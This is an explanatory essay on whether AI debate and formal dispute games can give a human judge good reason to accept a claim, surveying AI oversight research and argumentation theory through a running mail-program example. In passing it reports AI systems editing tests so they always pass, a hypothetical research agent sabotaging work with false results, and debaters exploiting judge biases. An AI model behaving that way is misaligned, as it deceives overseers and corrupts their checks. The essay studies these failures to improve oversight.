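# Can AI debate and other dispute games establish claims for a human judge?

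## What is a dispute game, and how would it be used to oversee AI?

A dispute game is an exchange under set rules in which one party, the defender, argues for a claim and another, the challenger, argues against it. Either the rules or a judge determines who wins. Logicians and argumentation theorists study these games for their own sake. AI researchers took them up in 2018, under the name "AI debate", so that people could supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for them to check directly. In AI debate, the two parties are usually AI systems, and the judge is a human or a weaker AI model standing in for a human.

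### The oversight problem

During training, people score or rank an AI system's outputs, and developers adjust the system to produce more of what scored well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Later, people check the system's work before they rely on it. Both steps assume that a person can tell good work from bad. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes how, if the people giving feedback cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, training teaches the system to sound truthful, whether or not it is truthful. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

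Programs can do some of the checking for people, such as running tests on code or comparing a numerical answer with the known one. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) also note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often cheat, for instance by editing the tests so that they always pass.

Software companies already have a mild version of the problem. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Among those asked to compare the present with the time before AI-written code, 47 per cent said they now more often review code less thoroughly than they would like, while 19 per cent said they do so less often. Subtly incorrect code had become more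 frequent according to 40 per cent and less frequent according to 26 per cent. These figures reflect developers' impressions rather than counts of faults, and part of the trouble is the volume of code. One developer described an AI-written fix that solved its intended problem but introduced a fault in how people view their mail, which the team noticed only after they had added the code.

Suppose an AI coding agent has rewritten the part of a mail program that loads the inbox. The program now keeps a copy of the message list on each device so that the inbox opens faster. The change is several thousand lines long and passes every test. The agent claims the change is safe, meaning that it breaks nothing that worked before. An engineer has an afternoon to decide whether to accept the change.

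She could ask another AI to look for faults. That helps if a fault is obvious once someone points it out. But the critic may be mistaken or exaggerate, and she may be no more able to judge the criticism than the code. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) started from this problem. An answer can have a flaw too subtle for a person to detect, but an alleged flaw can have flaws of its own, and so can the objection to it. The paper proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human, each objecting to the other's claims, until they reach something the human can judge.

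### The 2018 proposal

The procedure has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question. Here it is whether the change to the mail program is safe.
2. Each debater states an answer. Nothing stops them from giving the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. One instruction that Irving and colleagues suggest is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
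5. The winner gains what the loser loses (the game is zero-sum), so each debater does best by making its own victory as likely as possible.

In the mail case, one debater answers that the change is safe. The other answers that it is not, because a message a user deletes on her phone will still appear on her laptop, where the stored list is out of date. The first replies that the server notifies the laptop of every deletion. The second objects that a sleeping laptop misses the notification. The dispute now depends on what the program does when the laptop wakes up, and the engineer can settle that by reading a few lines of code or testing it.

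The judge's opinion may well change after every statement. In the paper's example, two debaters argue about whether someone should go on vacation to Alaska or Bali. Bali looks better until the debater for Alaska mentions that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and it looks better again once the other debater mentions expedited passport service. A judge who stopped the debate as soon as she felt sure could reach the wrong answer. So the debate continues, within its length limit, until a debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

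The debate also leaves out nearly everything relevant. Whether the change is safe depends on a large tree of points and counterpoints, covering deletions, shared mailboxes, full disks and so on, and the debaters follow a single path through it. A debater who drops one line of argument for another loses, and refuting one of an opponent's arguments is enough to win. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go. An amateur who could not evaluate a single move can watch two professionals play, count the score, and learn something about which of them is better. Similarly, the path a debate takes is evidence about the rest of the tree, because each side had every incentive to pick its strongest line. This inference depends on how good the debaters are, so if the challenger never thinks of sleeping laptops, the judge learns nothing about them from its defeat.

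The case for debate rests on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The reasoning is that a false claim has to fit many facts that the liar did not choose. In the paper's example, two debaters can see a photograph and the judge cannot. The honest debater says that the photograph shows a cat, and that a certain small rectangle contains its green eye. The liar, who claims it shows a dog, must explain the green and says that it is a blade of grass. But then there should also be green above or below the rectangle. Each lie needs another to support it, until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater can show to the judge.

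They also ran a small experiment with programs in place of people. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the two debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. When the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9 per cent of the images. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, so that it could adapt its lie as it went, the figure fell to 74.4 per cent. Pinning the liar down evidently matters. The result says little about arguments in natural language, though, since neither player could misreport a pixel and the judge had no prejudices to flatter. The authors themselves regard the central claim as an empirical matter, to be tested setting by setting. (They also prove a theorem about an idealised judge and perfect debaters, which concerns how hard a question such a debate could settle.)

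### One claim or two answers

The 2018 game is symmetric, with two debaters arguing for two answers and a judge choosing between them. Most experiments also use this format, but the experimenters assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, so one debater always has to argue for a falsehood, which the original proposal doesn't require.

Much of the theoretical work uses a defender and a challenger instead. Li and colleagues have an AI called Alice defend a piece of her own work while another, Bob, looks for flaws in it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a Proposer commits to an answer, a Responder tries to discredit it, and the judge rules on whether the transcript proves the answer correct, so the burden of proof lies with the Proposer. This game differs from the symmetric one when the defender has given reasons, even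 on a yes-or-no question, where attacking "safe" may look the same as arguing for "not safe". The challenger may show that the agent's argument for the safety of its change is flawed even though the change is perfectly safe. The agent then loses, and the engineer learns that this argument fails, but not that the program is broken.

### Training a system or deciding a case

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, although the engineer could also read a debate before she accepts the change. In training, copies of a model would debate a very large number of questions, and the verdicts would serve as rewards. To save human time, a second model, trained to predict human verdicts, would judge most of the debates. After training, the system can answer without a debate. The engineer would then be relying on a coding agent that had learned, in debates about other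 programs, that false assurances of safety lose.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on such training. The hypothetical system is an AI research agent that works inside an AI company and might sabotage the research by producing false results. Debate training is meant to put an upper limit on the share of its outputs that are bad, given several assumptions, including that the human verdicts are reliable enough. Some errors could remain, so the paper restricts its argument to settings where a few errors do little damage.

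Other researchers use debate to help a person with a single judgement. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people record whether they think a factual claim is true and how confident they are, question two AI debaters, and then judge the claim again. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares people's answers before and after they read one debate.

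Verdicts need to be reliable in different ways for the two uses. A training procedure can tolerate some mistaken verdicts if they don't all err in the same direction. If they do, the debaters will learn to exploit the bias, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) treats this as the default outcome unless the rules restrict the players. An engineer deciding whether to approve one change can rely on good average accuracy only if she has reason to think her case is typical. Lechner and colleagues add that checking an answer and teaching a system are separate problems. An answer can be checked if the rules ensure that a defender of the right answer can always win, but a system in training may still fail to find the winning arguments.

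### Consultancy and hidden information

Experimenters can test whether the opponent contributes anything by comparing debate with a setup that has no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced the usual one, which they named consultancy. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and the judge questions the consultant before choosing. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge reads about the same amount as in a debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), each question goes through consultancy twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once the wrong one.

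In the mail case, consultancy means the engineer talks only to the agent that wrote the change. She can ask what happens when a laptop has been asleep, but only if she thinks of it. Michael and colleagues describe this deliberately harsh set-up as a worst-case version of RLHF, because the consultant argues for a falsehood half the time and an ordinary assistant doesn't. Debate that beats consultancy has therefore beaten an adviser who is as likely to be wrong as right, but it may not beat the adviser people would actually consult.

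Experimenters also need debaters who are better than the judge at something. Irving and colleagues suggested replacing superior intelligence with an information asymmetry, in which the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues let human debaters read a science-fiction story but showed the judge only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story, which software verified as genuine. General knowledge was little use because the story was fiction, and in 91 per cent of the debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same arrangement with AI debaters.

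Hidden text is a convenient but imperfect stand-in for the engineer's difficulty. A judge who lacks a passage can read it once a debater quotes it, and often that settles the matter. The engineer has access to all the code, but there is too much of it, and she may look straight at the faulty line and see nothing wrong. Carro and colleagues studied a situation closer to hers. They had a strong model debate scientific and technological developments before people with no expertise in them, and gave the debaters no privileged access to the answers.

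### Four things that can happen at the end

Suppose the challenger says nothing more about the sleeping laptop and the engineer rules for the coding agent. The defender has then won the game, and anyone who knows the rules can confirm this from the record.

A challenger that stops objecting isn't necessarily convinced. Under the 2018 rules, a debater resigns because it doubts that it can persuade the judge. The challenger may have found a real fault and given up because the engineer couldn't follow the explanation, or it may have run out of turns. A challenger that attacks because training rewards successful attacks was never reporting an opinion, so its silence doesn't mean it has changed its mind.

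The judge can award a win without being persuaded. She might do so because the challenger left a point unanswered, as the rules require, and remain privately uneasy about the change. She might also be persuaded by the wrong things, such as a confident tone or a conclusion she already favoured. Michael and colleagues tracked persuasion by asking judges for a probability at every turn. Khan and colleagues measure persuasiveness separately from accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that are correct. They count one debater as more persuasive than another if judges choose its answer more than half the time after each has argued both sides. Computing this doesn't require knowing the right answers.

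Last, the judge may have good reason to believe that the change is safe. This depends on whether the challenger could have found a serious fault had there been one, whether it was trying to, and whether the engineer was competent to judge the point on which the dispute ended. Good reason does not guarantee truth, and a belief can be true by luck. Experimenters cannot observe good reason directly, so the nearest substitute is accuracy over many debates with known answers. If judges in a certain set-up are right nine times in ten, that is some reason to trust the next verdict, so long as the next case resembles the ones in the experiment.

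For oversight, establishing a claim means giving the judge good reason to accept it as true. A dispute game is only certain to produce a winner. The challenger may lose without being convinced, and the judge may be persuaded by something other than the merits. Under what conditions, then, does a defender's win give the judge good reason to accept the claim?

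## What does a defender show by surviving every challenge?

Disputes about pure logic are the simplest case because the rules alone determine who wins, without a judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) describes the games that the logicians Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz devised for such disputes. After the defender states a claim, the two players take turns either attacking something the other has stated or answering an attack. A player who must move but has no legal move loses.

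How a player attacks a statement depends on its form:

- **"A and B".** The attacker picks one half, and the speaker must state it.
- **"A or B".** The attacker asks which, and the speaker picks a half and states it.
- **"If A, then B".** The attacker states A, and the speaker must answer by stating B.
- **"Not A".** The attacker states A. The speaker has no answer to this and can only attack A in turn.

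These rules apply equally to both players, and in this tradition they give words like "and" and "or" their meaning. A player who says "A and B" must be ready to state whichever half the other player picks, while a player who says "A or B" chooses which half to state.

Another rule, the Formal Rule, applies only to the defender. The defender may make a basic statement (one with no "and", "or", "if" or "not" inside it) only after the challenger has made it, so the defender can never introduce a fact of its own.

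Here is a complete game about the claim "If A and B, then A":

1. The defender states "If A and B, then A."
2. The challenger attacks by stating "A and B."
3. The defender would like to answer with A, but the challenger has not yet stated A on its own, so the Formal Rule forbids it. The defender attacks "A and B" instead and asks for the first half.
4. The challenger has to state A.
5. The defender now states A, which answers the attack in step 2. The challenger has no move left and loses.

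Let A be "the server notifies every device of a deletion" and B be "every device is awake". The defender has just won a dispute by stating that the server notifies every device, but the engineer from the mail example has learned nothing about the server. The challenger stated A because that is how one attacks an "if", not because anybody had checked. The encyclopedia cites the logician Wilfrid Hodges, who points out that some attacks in these games help the other side. The defender has shown only that anyone who grants "A and B" has granted A.

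### One exchange and a winning strategy

Winning one game does not show that a claim is a logical truth. Take the claim "A, and if A then A". The second half is trivial, but A could be any statement, so the whole is not a logical truth. Suppose the challenger asks for the second half. The defender states "if A then A", the challenger attacks by stating A, and the defender repeats A and wins. Each player fixes at the start how many times it may attack the same statement, which keeps games finite. Here the limit is one, so the challenger cannot go back and ask for the first half. If the challenger had asked for the first half instead, the defender would have lost, because the Formal Rule forbids the defender to state A before the challenger does.

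A defender can also lose with a true claim by making a bad choice. "Either A and B, or if A then A" is a logical truth, because "if A then A" is always true. But a defender who picks "A and B" when the challenger asks which half holds will lose.

Logicians therefore study winning strategies rather than single exchanges. A winning strategy for the defender is a plan that gives a reply to every move the challenger could make and always ends in a win. The defender has one for "if A and B, then A", since the challenger never has a real choice, but not for "A, and if A then A", because the challenger can always ask for the first half. In these games one of the two players always has a winning strategy, but may not find it.

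The central result is that the defender has a winning strategy exactly when the claim is valid, that is, true whatever its basic statements mean. Walter Felscher gave the first correct and complete proof of the corresponding result for intuitionistic logic in 1985, and Nicolas Clerbout proved it for classical logic in 2014. The Formal Rule makes this result plausible, because if the defender can withstand every attack using only what the challenger has granted, the claim's truth doesn't depend on any particular fact. Winning a single game doesn't establish validity. Games are finite, so anyone can check who won one. If one win were enough, playing a game would be a general procedure for deciding whether any formula of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some") is valid, and no such procedure exists.

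Validity depends on the rules of the game, and changing only whether a player may revise an earlier answer changes which claims a defender can uphold. Suppose the defender claims "A or not A" and the challenger asks which one holds. The defender can't say A until the challenger has, so it says "not A", and the challenger attacks that by stating A. Under the stricter rules, a player may answer only the latest open attack, so the defender can't return to the original question and loses. These rules produce intuitionistic logic, which mathematicians use when they want a proof of "A or B" to settle which of the two holds. Under the more liberal rules, which produce classical logic, the defender can go back, change its answer to A, and win.

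### Arguments that attack one another

"The change to the mail program is safe" is not a logical truth. A reasonable argument for it can still face an objection about laptops that no analysis of the words "and" and "if" would have produced. Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995) proposed a theory for disputes like this. The theory ignores what arguments are made of and represents a dispute as an argumentation framework, which is a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which.

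The mail dispute gives a small one:

- **a:** The change is safe, because the server tells every device about every deletion.
- **b:** A sleeping laptop misses the message from the server.
- **c:** A laptop reloads the whole list when it wakes.

Here c attacks b, and b attacks a. Intuitively, c defends a, and Dung's definitions formalize this. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if S attacks every attacker of the argument. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and each of its members is acceptable with respect to it. So {a} is not admissible, since nothing in it attacks b, but {c} and {a, c} both are. An argument passes the permissive standard if at least one admissible set contains it, so a passes because it belongs to {a, c}.

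The stricter standard, which Dung calls grounded, builds up from arguments that have no attackers. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S. F(∅) contains only c, because only c has no attackers. F({c}) contains both c and a, because c attacks b, which attacks a. Applying F again adds nothing. The grounded extension is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged, which here is {a, c}, so a passes both standards in the chain.

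The standards give different results when two arguments attack each other. Dung uses a stock example about Richard Nixon. Argument r says that Nixon was not a pacifist because he was a Republican, and argument q says that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. The set {r} is admissible because its only attacker is q, and r attacks q in return. The set {q} is admissible for the same reason. Each argument therefore passes the permissive standard, even though nobody could consistently accept both. Neither passes the grounded standard, because both have attackers, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty.

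A third argument can break such a tie. Dung's paper opens with representatives of two countries at war arguing over which is blocking negotiations. One says that the other's government doesn't recognise his, and the other replies that the reverse is also true. These two arguments attack each other, so neither man has won yet. The first man then adds that the other's government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. This argument attacks the reply and is not itself attacked, so F(∅) now contains the accusation of terrorism, and the next step adds the first man's original argument. He has had the last word, which is the principle Dung set out to capture. The result doesn't depend on whether the accusation is true.

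### Playing for each standard

Dung's definitions pick out sets of arguments that can be computed without a debate. Caminada, in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, describes games that lead to the same verdicts.

In the permissive game, the defender begins by accepting an argument. The challenger then names an argument that attacks one the defender has accepted, points out that the defender must reject it, and asks on what grounds. The defender must reply with an argument that attacks the one the challenger named. The defender may repeat an answer, but the challenger may not repeat a question. The challenger wins by showing that the defender has both accepted and rejected the same argument, or by asking a question that has no answer. The defender wins if the challenger runs out of questions. Caminada likens this to Socratic discussion and to cross-examination in court, where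 the questioner need not hold any view of her own.

The chain and the Nixon case each take three moves. In the chain, the defender accepts a, the challenger asks why it rejects b, and the defender answers "because of c", which the challenger cannot question. In the Nixon case, the defender accepts r, the challenger asks why it rejects q, and the defender answers "because of r". That answer is circular but not contradictory, and the challenger has no other question. Another defender could win for q in the same way.

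The permissive game does rule out some claims. Suppose two witnesses contradict each other and both contradict the suspect. A defender who accepts the suspect's story has to reject the first witness's testimony, but the only ground for doing so is the second witness's testimony, which the defender must also reject. The challenger wins by pointing this out.

In the grounded game the burden of proof lies with the defender, who says that an argument *has to be* the case. The challenger needs to say only that some attacker of it *can be* the case. An objection falls once the challenger has conceded an argument that attacks it, and the challenger must concede an argument once every objection to it has fallen. If any argument comes up twice, other than in a concession or a retraction, the game stops and the defender loses. On the chain, the play runs as follows:

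1. The defender says a has to be the case.
2. The challenger says b can be the case.
3. The defender says c has to be the case.
4. The challenger has no objection to c and concedes it.
5. The challenger gives up b, which c attacks.
6. The challenger concedes a.

In the Nixon case, the defender says r has to be the case and the challenger says q can be. The defender can only reply with r again, so the game stops and the defender loses. A defender of q also loses.

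Caminada explains the difference in terms of reasonable positions. Someone who holds a reasonable position accepts an argument exactly when she rejects all its attackers, rejects it exactly when she accepts at least one attacker, and otherwise suspends judgement. The defender can win the permissive game if the argument is accepted in at least one reasonable position, and the grounded game only if it is accepted in all of them. This difference matters greatly for oversight, because a win in the permissive game shows only that an onlooker can accept the claim without contradicting herself, and she may be equally free to accept its opposite. After a win in the grounded game, she can't reasonably reject the claim or suspend judgement on it, provided she agrees about which arguments there are and which attack which.

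An intermediate test, for what Dung and others call the ideal standard, checks directly for a rival claim that is just as defensible. The players first play the permissive game. They then replay it for each argument the defender rejected along the way, this time trying to uphold that argument. If any of those arguments survives, the original defence fails the test. In the Nixon case, r can be defended in the first game but fails the test because q can be defended too.

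### When one game is enough

In both of Caminada's games, a single completed win proves that the argument meets the standard, whereas a single win in the games of Lorenzen and Lorenz could be luck. The permissive game cannot end in the defender's favour until the challenger has raised every attacker of every argument the defender used. By then the defender's arguments form an admissible set, which anyone can find in the record of the game. *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics* lists proof by a single win among the advantages of Caminada's game for the strict standard over earlier ones.

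In one of the earlier games, each move had to attack the move before it, so the dispute followed a single line. If an argument has two attackers and the defender can answer only one of them, a challenger who picks that one loses, even though the argument should not pass. To show that an argument passes, the defender needs a full winning strategy, which is a tree with a branch for every choice of attack. Such trees can become enormous. In an example Caminada works through, adding two layers of arguments doubles the number of branches. His own game needs only two moves for each argument it settles, or sixteen moves for the eight arguments in the smallest case.

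The 2018 design for AI debate also follows a single line of argument and relies on the challenger to choose its strongest one. Caminada's rules instead require the challenger to go through every line.

The tree can also show what kind of support a claim has. Jha, Belardinelli and Toni (2019), in *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory*, give a small framework in which the defender can answer the same objection in two ways. One reply and the objection attack each other, so the two sides can repeat themselves forever. The defender never contradicts itself, which is enough for the permissive standard. The other reply has no attackers, so the dispute ends, and this strategy also meets the grounded standard. Both replies defend the same claim, and a careless defender could win with the circular one even though the better one was available.

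### Answering each objection on its own terms

Both of Dung's standards require the defender to have one consistent set of arguments that answers every objection. Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026) argue in *Tenability and Weak Semantics* that this can be unfair, using an example with characters from a murder mystery. Miss Scarlett says she was not at the scene of the crime. Colonel Mustard says he saw her leaving by the west exit at the time, and Mr Green says he saw her leaving by the east exit. Mrs White rebuts Mustard by testifying that he and Professor Plum were with her in the lounge all evening. Plum rebuts Green by testifying that Green and Mrs White were with him in the study all evening. But White and Plum contradict each other, so no consistent defence can use both testimonies, and Miss Scarlett fails the admissible standard.

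Mustard and Green also contradict each other, so no accuser could press both accusations as one story. Andrews and colleagues use the name "Master versus Ignoramus" for this imbalance, in which the defender must be consistent but the challenger need not be. Under their alternative, tenability, the challenger must commit to a consistent line of attack, and the defender may choose a reply to fit it. Miss Scarlett can then call White against Mustard or Plum against Green.

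The simplest version, static tenability, covers one round. A set of arguments A is statically tenable if, for every finite conflict-free set of objections B, the defender can extend A to a conflict-free set C that attacks every member of B that attacks it. A statically tenable set can still fail in a longer dispute, because a reply that works now may rule out one the defender needs later. In one of the paper's examples, the defender can answer the opening objection in two ways, but each leaves the defender unable to answer a different follow-up consistently.

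The other two versions therefore let the dispute continue, and neither side may drop or contradict anything it has said. In *strong tenability*, only the defender has to back up its own arguments. The defender in that example loses, but Andrews and colleagues think it could fairly complain that the challenger raised a new objection without having defended the old one. In *tenability* proper, the challenger must also answer attacks on its objections, and the same defender wins with the same arguments, so a defender's win shows less when the challenger has more to defend.

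The table gives the result when both sides play as well as possible. The third row concerns an objection that undermines itself, such as a log entry that reads "every entry in this log is wrong". Under Dung's standards, such an objection still counts as an attack that needs an answer, but under tenability a consistent challenger can't use it.

| What stands against the claim | Permissive | Grounded | Tenability |
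|---|---|---|---|
| An objection that an unopposed argument answers | Defender wins | Defender wins | Defender wins |
| A rival argument, where the two attack each other | Defender wins | Defender loses | Defender wins |
| An objection that attacks itself | Defender loses | Defender loses | Defender wins |
| Two conflicting objections, each answerable only by the other | Defender loses | Defender loses | Defender loses |
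| Two conflicting objections, each with its own reply, where the replies conflict | Defender loses | Defender loses | Defender wins |

Every admissible set is also tenable in all three senses, so tenability is the weaker demand. Miss Scarlett's denial is tenable, but the case against her meets the stronger standard and her denial does not. Mustard's testimony is consistent with Plum's, and together they answer the other witnesses, since Plum contradicts White and puts Green in the study. The two testimonies therefore form an admissible set. A juror who heard only that Scarlett had survived every consistent challenge would miss this important difference between her denial and the case against her.

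Andrews and colleagues say they want to model whether a claim is plausible rather than whether someone can prove it, and they leave standards of proof to other theories. Deciding whether a claim is tenable or strongly tenable is also PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that no known method is fast on all large frameworks.

### Arguments that nobody raised

All of these results take the list of arguments as given. Suppose we add a fourth argument to the mail example, d: a laptop in battery-saving mode skips the reload. Now d attacks c, and nothing attacks d. The grounded extension becomes {b, d}, and no admissible set contains a. The defender can no longer defend a, even though the defender's own arguments haven't changed. A valid formula can't lose its standing this way, because its winning strategy already covers every attack the rules allow.

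In his chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020), Federico Castagna stresses that people and machines with limited time never consider every argument. He designs his games for reasoners who work with a finite part of the framework. Winning one of these games justifies a claim only by the standard that game represents.

Software can at least make the dependence visible. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that explains verdicts using the grounded game. One of its built-in cases is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a lawsuit between two men over a baseball, represented by 77 arguments and 24 attacks. A language model translates between plain English and the formal notation, but a conventional program computes what follows. Users can switch an assumption on or off and see which conclusions change. For example, when they switch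 on an assumption about equity, the conclusion that the two men should share the proceeds goes from absent to undecided. Somebody still had to write the 77 arguments, and the program can't determine whether adding another would overturn the result.

What the engineer could learn from her coding agent's win depends on the game. A winning strategy in a game like Lorenzen and Lorenz's would show that the agent's conclusion follows from its assumptions, for instance that the inbox is always correct if laptops reload on waking and the server never drops a message. She would still have to check the assumptions. A win in one of Caminada's games would show that the claim can be defended against everything on a written list and, under the grounded rules, that no reasonable reader of that list could decline to accept it. She would still have to ask who wrote the list. An open-ended debate of the 2018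 kind has no list, follows a single path, and lets the challenger resign, so the record of a win would by itself show only that this challenger had no further objections on this occasion.

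## When should an onlooker accept a claim the challenger still doubts?

Suppose the challenger in the mail dispute loses and then says it still doubts the change is safe. Its doubt may be reasonable, because whether a player loses depends on what it says and when, and the rules can make it grant things it has no reason to believe. The engineer has to decide whether the result gives her a reason to accept the claim even though it gave the challenger none.

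### Conceding without believing

Prakken's *Models of Persuasion Dialogue* reviews formal rules for dialogues in which people who disagree try to persuade one another. Each player has a list of commitments, the positions they have publicly taken. Players add a statement to their list by claiming or conceding it and remove it by retracting it, while asking "why?" leaves the list unchanged. Prakken assumes no connection between this list and what the player privately believes.

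In the running example, Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga concedes the airbag but cites newspaper reports of airbags expanding without cause. Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable about technology. Olga then mentions the car's high top speed, and Paul withdraws his claim. The withdrawal changes his commitments, but the rules don't require him to stop believing that his car is safe.

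The argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, whose 1995 system Prakken describes, also distinguish two kinds of commitment. A player must defend an assertion if challenged, but need not defend a concession. A concession is still a commitment, though, and if a player's commitments together imply something the opponent has asserted, the player must either concede that as well or retract one of the commitments. Suppose Olga has granted that Paul's car has an airbag and then, just to move the discussion along, grants that a car with an airbag is safe. She must now concede that Paul's car is safe or retract something she granted.

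The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* describes medieval debates called *obligationes*, in which one disputant accepted a statement for the sake of argument, usually a false one, and answered questions as if it were true. His opponent tried to make him contradict himself. A disputant who avoided contradiction had shown that he could reason consistently from a falsehood, but nobody present would have concluded that the falsehood was true.

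Some rules even force a player to concede when it has a good objection. Prakken finds this in a system by Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud. Suppose the coding agent believes that laptops reload the message list on waking, and that if they do, the change is safe. The challenger believes that laptops don't reload. The agent opens by claiming that the change is safe. Under one version of the rules, the challenger must take the agent's commitments into account when deciding what to accept. Those commitments now include the claim itself, so the challenger can construct a trivial argument for it ("it is safe, so it is safe"). It has no argument against the claim, because its belief about laptops undermines the agent's reason without showing that the change is unsafe. It therefore has to concede at once, and the agent never has to state its reason. Prakken suggests letting players reason only from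 their own beliefs and commitments, or letting them weigh how reliable the source of a statement is.

### Losing for lack of time, skill or proof

Walton and Krabbe's dialogues end after a fixed number of turns. The rules in Prakken's *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (2005) instead determine a current winner at every stage. A move stands if the other side has surrendered to it or if no attack on it stands, and the defender is ahead whenever the opening claim stands. If time runs out just after the agent has said that laptops reload on waking, the agent wins, even if the challenger was about to mention battery-saving mode.

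A challenger's continued objections also prove little. Prakken notes that players under his rules can lie and can delay defeat by continuing to attack.

Lack of memory can have the same effect as lack of time. *Logic and Games* describes games by Pavel Pudlák in which an attorney knows that the accused is guilty and tries to make him contradict something he said earlier. The attorney keeps a record of the answers, but sometimes has to drop an item to make room. He can always win if he has enough memory, and logicians want to know how much he needs. With less than that, he can fail to expose a man he knows is lying, and the failure would give him no reason to change his mind.

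A challenger can also lose because it has the burden of proof. In most of the games described so far, the defender had to support the claim. Rhode (2017) uses the name dialogical egalitarianism for the general principle that anyone who asserts something must support it when questioned or retract it. The rival view, dialogical foundationalism, lets some claims stand until somebody supports their denial. Suppose the engineer's company treated its coding agent's claims this way and accepted every change unless the challenger demonstrated a fault. A challenger with a well-founded suspicion but no demonstration would lose, and the verdict "no fault shown" would be correct even though the suspicion was justified, much as a prosecutor loses a case against someone who is probably guilty.

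Prakken separates two kinds of dialogue by how they end. In pure persuasion, the defender wins only if the other side becomes committed to the claim. In conflict resolution, something else, such as a third party's ruling, can decide the outcome. Courts, for example, convict suspects who maintain their innocence. AI debate is also conflict resolution, since a judge rules whether or not the debaters agree. The engineer therefore doesn't need the challenger's agreement to reach a verdict, but she does need some other reason to think the verdict is right.

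### Why winning should bear on truth

Wilfrid Hodges raised a similar problem for the logical games of Lorenzen and Lorenz. If a game is supposed to explain something, we need to know what a player achieves by winning it. *Logic and Games*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he wrote with Jouko Väänänen, calls this the Dawkins question, after Richard Dawkins's remark about finding a suitable actor for metaphors of purpose. For the medieval debates, the answer is roughly clear. Lorenzen claimed that his games justified both intuitionist and classical logic, but according to the entry he never gave a convincing answer. He also failed to distinguish stating something from assuming it, conceding it or committing oneself to it.

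The objection leaves the link between winning strategies and validity intact. But logicians chose the rules to make this link hold, which took "a certain amount of pushing and shoving", according to the entry. If we trust the game only because it picks out the formulas we already count as valid, it can't be our reason for counting them as valid. In the symposium that Hodges and Krabbe published in 2001, Hodges concluded that games provide useful metaphors and representations of logical ideas but don't analyse those ideas.

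Krabbe, who had worked with Walton on commitment, defends the games in *Dialogue Logic Restituted*. He presents them as a model of immanent criticism, which tests a philosophical position using what its holder already accepts. He also extends the games to look more like a rational discussion, and proposes a notion of winning between winning one play and presenting a full winning strategy. In his view, rational discussion is plausibly a more basic idea than proof, so it makes sense to explain proof in terms of discussion.

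This is a good answer to Hodges's question about what games are for, but it doesn't help an onlooker much. If a position survives immanent criticism, its holder can maintain it without giving up anything else she believes, but a consistent set of falsehoods can also pass that test. The intermediate notion of winning is closer to what the engineer needs, because a long debate covers more than a single exchange does, though far less than a complete strategy would. Even then, something has to connect the game with the facts about the program.

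The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's games connect winning to truth. Take the claim "every deleted message disappears from every device". The challenger picks a deleted message and a device, and the defender wins if the message is gone from that device. The challenger chooses whenever the claim contains "every" or "and", the defender chooses whenever it contains "some" or "or", and the game ends with a simple statement that is factually true or false. The defender has a winning strategy exactly when the original claim is true. In a single play, though, the defender can win with a false claim. For example, if messages remain only on phones that were switched off, the defender still wins when the challenger picks a phone that was on all day.

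### A sceptic who can be convinced

In all these games, the challenger opposes the claim. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), describes a challenger who loses nothing by accepting one. She treats a deductive proof as a dialogue between a Prover and a Skeptic. The Skeptic grants the premises, perhaps only provisionally, and the Prover then tries to show step by step that the conclusion follows. The Skeptic can ask why a step follows, or offer a counterexample, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. If every step is clear and no counterexample turns up, the Skeptic accepts that the conclusion follows and now has a proof.

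Her account answers the Dawkins question directly, because the Prover explains to a critical listener why the conclusion holds if the premises do. It also makes agreement more informative. A challenger that loses by conceding has a motive to hold out against a good argument, whereas a Skeptic normally stays unconvinced only because a step is unclear or wrong. But someone who grants "laptops reload on waking" for the sake of the proof can be convinced by every step and still doubt that laptops reload. And a Skeptic who gains nothing by finding a fault may not search hard for one.

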